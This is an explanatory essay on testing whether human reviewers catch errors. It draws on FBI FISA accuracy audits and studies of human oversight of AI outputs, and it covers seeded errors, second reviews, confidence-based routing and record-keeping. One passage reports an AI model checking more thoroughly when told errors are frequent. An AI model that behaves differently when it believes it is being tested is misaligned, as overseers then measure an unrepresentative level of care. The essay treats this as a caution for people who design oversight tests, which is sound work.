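An institution can give its reviewers training and full authority, as the EU's AI Act requires, and still not know how many mistakes they catch. To find out, someone has to compare reviewed decisions with the underlying evidence. In the United States, government auditors did this with applications for secret surveillance.

### Checking surveillance applications against their sources

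The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the FBI wiretap or search people in the United States to gather foreign intelligence, if a special court approves. The judges hear only the government's side, and the target rarely gets a chance to challenge the order later. *50 U.S.C. § 1804* requires each application to include a sworn statement of facts, and the judges rely on its accuracy.

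In November 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, which require an agent to assemble a file containing a supporting document for each factual statement in an application. A supervisor must then check the application against this "Woods File", and the agent and supervisor both sign a form.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), an internal watchdog, examined four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its December 2019 report identified 17 significant errors or omissions, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* describes one omission, in which the FBI did not tell the court that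 Page had been an approved "operational contact" for another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and that he had told that agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had not shown probable cause.

To find out whether the Page case was unusual, DOJ OIG auditors reviewed 29 of the 3,399 applications concerning Americans and US residents between October 2014 and September 2019 (*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures*, 2021). The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application.

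FBI lawyers then rechecked all 29 applications and searched for evidence outside the Woods Files. The department reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the applications:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Statement differed from its source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found anywhere | 17 |
| Wrong source named | 15 |
| Material error | 4 |

An error is "material" if it could influence the court's decision on probable cause. One application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement officers. The department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's findings. For another 209 statements, the Woods File lacked adequate support, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. A wider search found that at least 183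 of more than 7,000 applications had missing or incomplete files.

The FBI emphasised that few of the errors mattered. In the first 14 applications, it counted about 2,651 factual statements and 64 errors, only one of them material. One field office complained that agents were being diverted into creating "picture perfect Woods binders". This complaint has some merit, because a wrong date usually matters less than a missing fact about an informant. But the department judged the importance of its own errors, and the auditors did not assess it independently. Field staff also dismissed 30 of the auditors' concerns that department lawyers later confirmed as errors, including a material omission that one office had called "subjective".

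The auditors chose the 29 applications by hand, so their results do not give an error rate for all 3,399. They also did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out, so an application that omitted Page's work for the other agency could have passed if every remaining statement had a supporting document.

The results also don't show what share of errors the supervisors caught. The audit found many that they missed, but nobody had recorded which errors they corrected before signing, and a signature was usually the only evidence of their checks.

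The department already reviewed applications for accuracy, but it told field offices in advance which ones it would examine. Its reports on error trends came out up to two years late and did not try to explain the causes. After the audits began, the department stopped giving advance notice and started checking a sample of applications for omitted facts. The FBI also required agents who knew the case to swear to the facts, which headquarters staff had previously done, often without knowing the details.

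In 2020 the attorney general authorised a new FBI Office of Internal Auditing. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) found that the office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and that its staff learned in March 2025 that the office would become part of another division. The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance* reported that the FBI's director had closed the office. According to DOJ OIG, the FBI described the change as a reorganisation that still needed the Justice Department's approval.

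The same 2025 review examined how FBI staff searched a database of intercepted communications. Improper searches had fallen substantially after several reforms, including an audit of every search that staff identified as concerning an American. But the total number of searches had fallen too, and some officials worried that staff were avoiding searches they should have made.

### Four ways to test reviewers

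Besides comparing decisions with their sources, an institution can plant errors, have someone else repeat the review, or wait to see what happens.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random source audit | Errors that remain after review | Evidence missing from the files |
| Seeded errors | The catch rate for planted errors | Real errors of other kinds |
| Second independent review | Errors that one reviewer missed | Errors that both missed |
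| Following outcomes | Mistakes that later become visible | Mistakes that leave no trace |

A random sample avoids the problem of hand-picked cases, but finding no errors in it doesn't prove that the other decisions are correct. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 still has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing no errors. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 5% for 60 cases and 1% for 300.

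This assumes that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only half, they could find no errors in a sample of 60 even with an error rate of about 10%.

A source audit can also measure how well reviewers catch errors if the institution has kept both the original recommendation and the final decision. The auditors work out the right answer for each sampled case, then count how many wrong recommendations the reviewers corrected and how many correct ones they wrongly overturned. But this takes much more work than planting errors, because if only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the auditors have to examine about 1,000 cases to find 50 errors.

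### Fifty seeded errors

An institution can test its reviewers by planting deliberately wrong cases, called seeded errors, among real ones. If it plants 50 and the reviewers catch 20, their measured catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%.

Suppose the reviewers handle 1,000 real recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. At a 40% catch rate, they correct about 20. If they also override 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they create 19 new errors, so review reduces the total from 50 to 49.

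The test does not show whether review helps. At the low end of the interval, the reviewers would correct only 14 errors and total errors would rise to 55, while at the high end they would correct 27 and the total would fall to 42. The institution would need about 200 seeded errors to halve the interval's width. It would also need correct cases with known answers, because seeded errors don't measure the false override rate.

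The override rate cannot replace this test. The reviewers in this example override 39 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 3.9%. Others with the same rate could end up with 11 errors if every override were correct, or about 85 if they chose what to override at random. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, but in all of these cases 3.9% looks reassuringly close to the machine's 5%.

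### Are the planted errors realistic?

Planted errors measure the catch rate for real errors only if they are about as hard to notice. Suppose an institution plants 25 wrong dates and 25 omissions, and reviewers catch 18 of the dates and 2 of the omissions, or 40% overall. If the 50 real errors are 40 omissions and 10 wrong dates, reviewers who catch each type at the same rate will catch about 10, or 21%. If they also introduce 19 errors by overriding correct decisions, the total rises from 50 to about 59.

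The institution can reduce this problem by copying mistakes found in source audits and reporting a separate catch rate for each type. It still cannot copy a type of mistake that nobody has discovered. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, so published catch rates cannot replace an institution's own tests.

Reviewers may also work differently if errors are more common in the test than in practice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, tested this on an AI model that checked financial statements. The model could look up one line at a time, and the researchers told it how often the statements contained errors. It looked up more lines when the stated error rate was higher, and it missed no errors when that rate was 10% or more. A test with many planted errors would therefore have shown this reviewer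 at its most careful. The paper warns that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, but people may react similarly if they start to see more errors than usual.

To avoid this, an institution can plant errors rarely and over a long period. If one case in 100 has a planted error, it takes 5,000 cases to collect 50 results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting errors regularly because it also gives reviewers practice in checking. The institution also has to remove every planted case before anyone acts on it. In intelligence work, a false report left in the files could later become evidence against a real person.

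### Asking a second reviewer

An institution can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same cases separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 25, with 10 errors on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer catches half of all errors. If those 25 errors are half of the total, there are about 50. Together the reviewers found 35, so they both missed about 15.

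This calculation works only if the two reviewers make independent mistakes and the errors they report are real. If both read the same summary, neither can find the evidence missing from it, so the estimate leaves out errors caused by those omissions.

The FBI's supervisors were also poor second reviewers, in their case because they knew the investigation and could believe a statement without looking for the document behind it. DOJ OIG recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file. But a second reviewer can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues tested their oversight framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of the two designated overseers was responsible.

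A second AI system can make the same mistakes as the first. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight setups. On 191 questions, all eight setups chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. When she kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. An institution that tests its reviewers only on undisputed cases could overstate their accuracy in the same way.

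### Following what happens next

Outcomes provide evidence from outside the original file. They are most useful when a wrong decision eventually becomes obvious, as when approved software crashes. They are much less useful for surveillance, because whether a wiretap reveals a crime doesn't show whether the application for it was accurate.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI for AI research track defects in randomly selected outputs. For each output, they would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, how serious any defects were and how long they took to appear. The delay matters because defects in recent work have had less time to appear. If people usually discover defects after six months, last month's decisions will look better than last year's even if reviewers have not improved. A fair comparison counts only defects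 that appear within the same period, such as the first 90 days after each decision.

### Which cases reach a person?

If nobody has time to review everything, an institution can send only some cases to people. The result then depends on three things: how well the system selects cases, how accurate it is on the rest, and how often people get their share right. Chatrath and colleagues combine them as follows:

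overall accuracy = share accepted automatically × accuracy of those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

Chatrath and colleagues studied AI agents that audit medical records. Their system sent a case to a person when the agent reported low confidence. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the system decided about 70% of the test cases automatically, and the agent was right on about 84% of those. Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review the other 30%. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, which gives an overall accuracy of about 86%.

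That assumption also limits overall accuracy to 90%, however the work is divided, because the agents were never more than 90% accurate on the cases they kept.

Chatrath and colleagues calculated the minimum success rate reviewers would need for each arrangement to meet a target of 76%, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The minimum was 68% with Sonnet 5, 81% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna. An institution can compare these figures with its own reviewers' measured success rate, using the low end of the confidence interval to be cautious.

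The success rate differs from the catch rate because it also counts correct recommendations that reviewers leave alone. Suppose the recommendation is wrong in half of the cases sent to reviewers, and each case has only two possible answers. Reviewers who catch 40% of the wrong recommendations and override 2% of the correct ones will get 69% of cases right. That would barely be enough with Sonnet 5 and fall well short with GPT-5.4. The medical audits had four possible verdicts, so real reviewers could also replace one wrong answer with another.

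Improving reviewers may help about as much as improving the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags possible mistakes in US food benefit cases for staff to check. Seventeen jurisdictions reached the target when staff corrected 60% of the real errors it flagged, and 21 did when staff corrected all of them. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% had the same effect. More jurisdictions reached the target when staff also reviewed unflagged cases as usual, because this caught some errors the AI had missed.

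A confidence score can also be a poor way to choose cases. Yorke tested a rule that would send any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person. Depending on the setup, the rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, although all the setups were about equally accurate. In the setup where it selected the fewest, the model wrote out its reasoning first, and the software may have taken the score from a point before the final answer. An institution that tested its reviewers only on the selected cases would have missed this problem, so it should also send them some randomly chosen cases that the system would have accepted.

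### Records, time and pressure

All of these tests depend on records. For each case, an institution should keep the original inputs, the version and settings of the AI system, what the reviewer saw, and the decision before and after review. Some FBI agents used one Woods File for an application and all its renewals, and removed documents that the latest version no longer needed, so nobody could use the file to check the earlier applications. Canada's intelligence service had destroyed its original notes, which made its summaries similarly hard to check.

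Researchers have the same problem. Yorke tested 17 setups but could analyse only eight, because she lost raw outputs when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted. When she repeated one setup five months later, she could not rule out that the company had changed the model in the meantime.

The institution should test reviewers under normal working conditions. Suppose a careful check takes 15 minutes, but two reviewers share 400 cases a week and have 30 hours each to review them, which leaves nine minutes per case. A test without a time limit would overstate how many errors they catch on the job, however skilled they are. Comparing its catch rate with the rate at nine minutes would show how much the workload matters. The institution can test for automation bias in the same way, by comparing catch rates with and without the AI's recommendation.

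Reviewers may also notice an error and approve the decision anyway. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. To detect errors that reviewers notice but approve, an institution can ask them for a confidential judgement before they make the official decision. If they recognise 35 of 50 seeded errors but override only 20, more training will not fix the 15 they recognised but did not override. Reviewers may need protection from managers who punish disagreement, or a way to report their disagreement to someone outside the team that runs the system.

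### When is checking worth the cost?

In the experiment with financial statements, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error resulted in ten lost hours. Nine lookups were enough to find any planted error, so a full check took 27 minutes. Checking everything was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

When reviewers are less reliable, errors must be more common to justify the same effort. If a 27-minute check catches only 40% of errors, it is worthwhile only when more than about 11% of cases are wrong, even if the reviewer never makes a correct case wrong. An institution that does not know what share of errors its reviewers catch cannot calculate this threshold, so it may conduct reviews that are not worth the effort or skip worthwhile ones.

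Hours are a poor measure of some harms, such as wrongful imprisonment. In those cases the institution has to decide how much effort it is willing to put into preventing one mistake, and state that amount openly.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All four tests need some way to tell right decisions from wrong ones, but sometimes even experts cannot agree. In 2006 a member of parliament asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of Yorke's setups classified the question as law and crime, while the other three setups chose social welfare. Both answers are reasonable, so an institution would learn little about its reviewers by counting either as an error.

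Even in preventive detention, where wrongful detentions stay hidden, an institution can test reviewers on smaller questions that can be answered, such as whether the summary accurately reports a document or whether two reports come from the same informant.

An institution can also test whether reviewers recognise when they lack enough information. In 150 of the 750 medical cases that Chatrath and colleagues used, the correct verdict was that the question had no clear answer, usually because the record lacked the necessary data. An institution could take a well-supported detention file, remove every indication of where the main allegation came from, and give it to a panel. At Guantánamo, the panel Stephen Abraham sat on would probably have rejected such a file, while the panel that reviewed Huzaifa Parhat's detention would probably have approved it.
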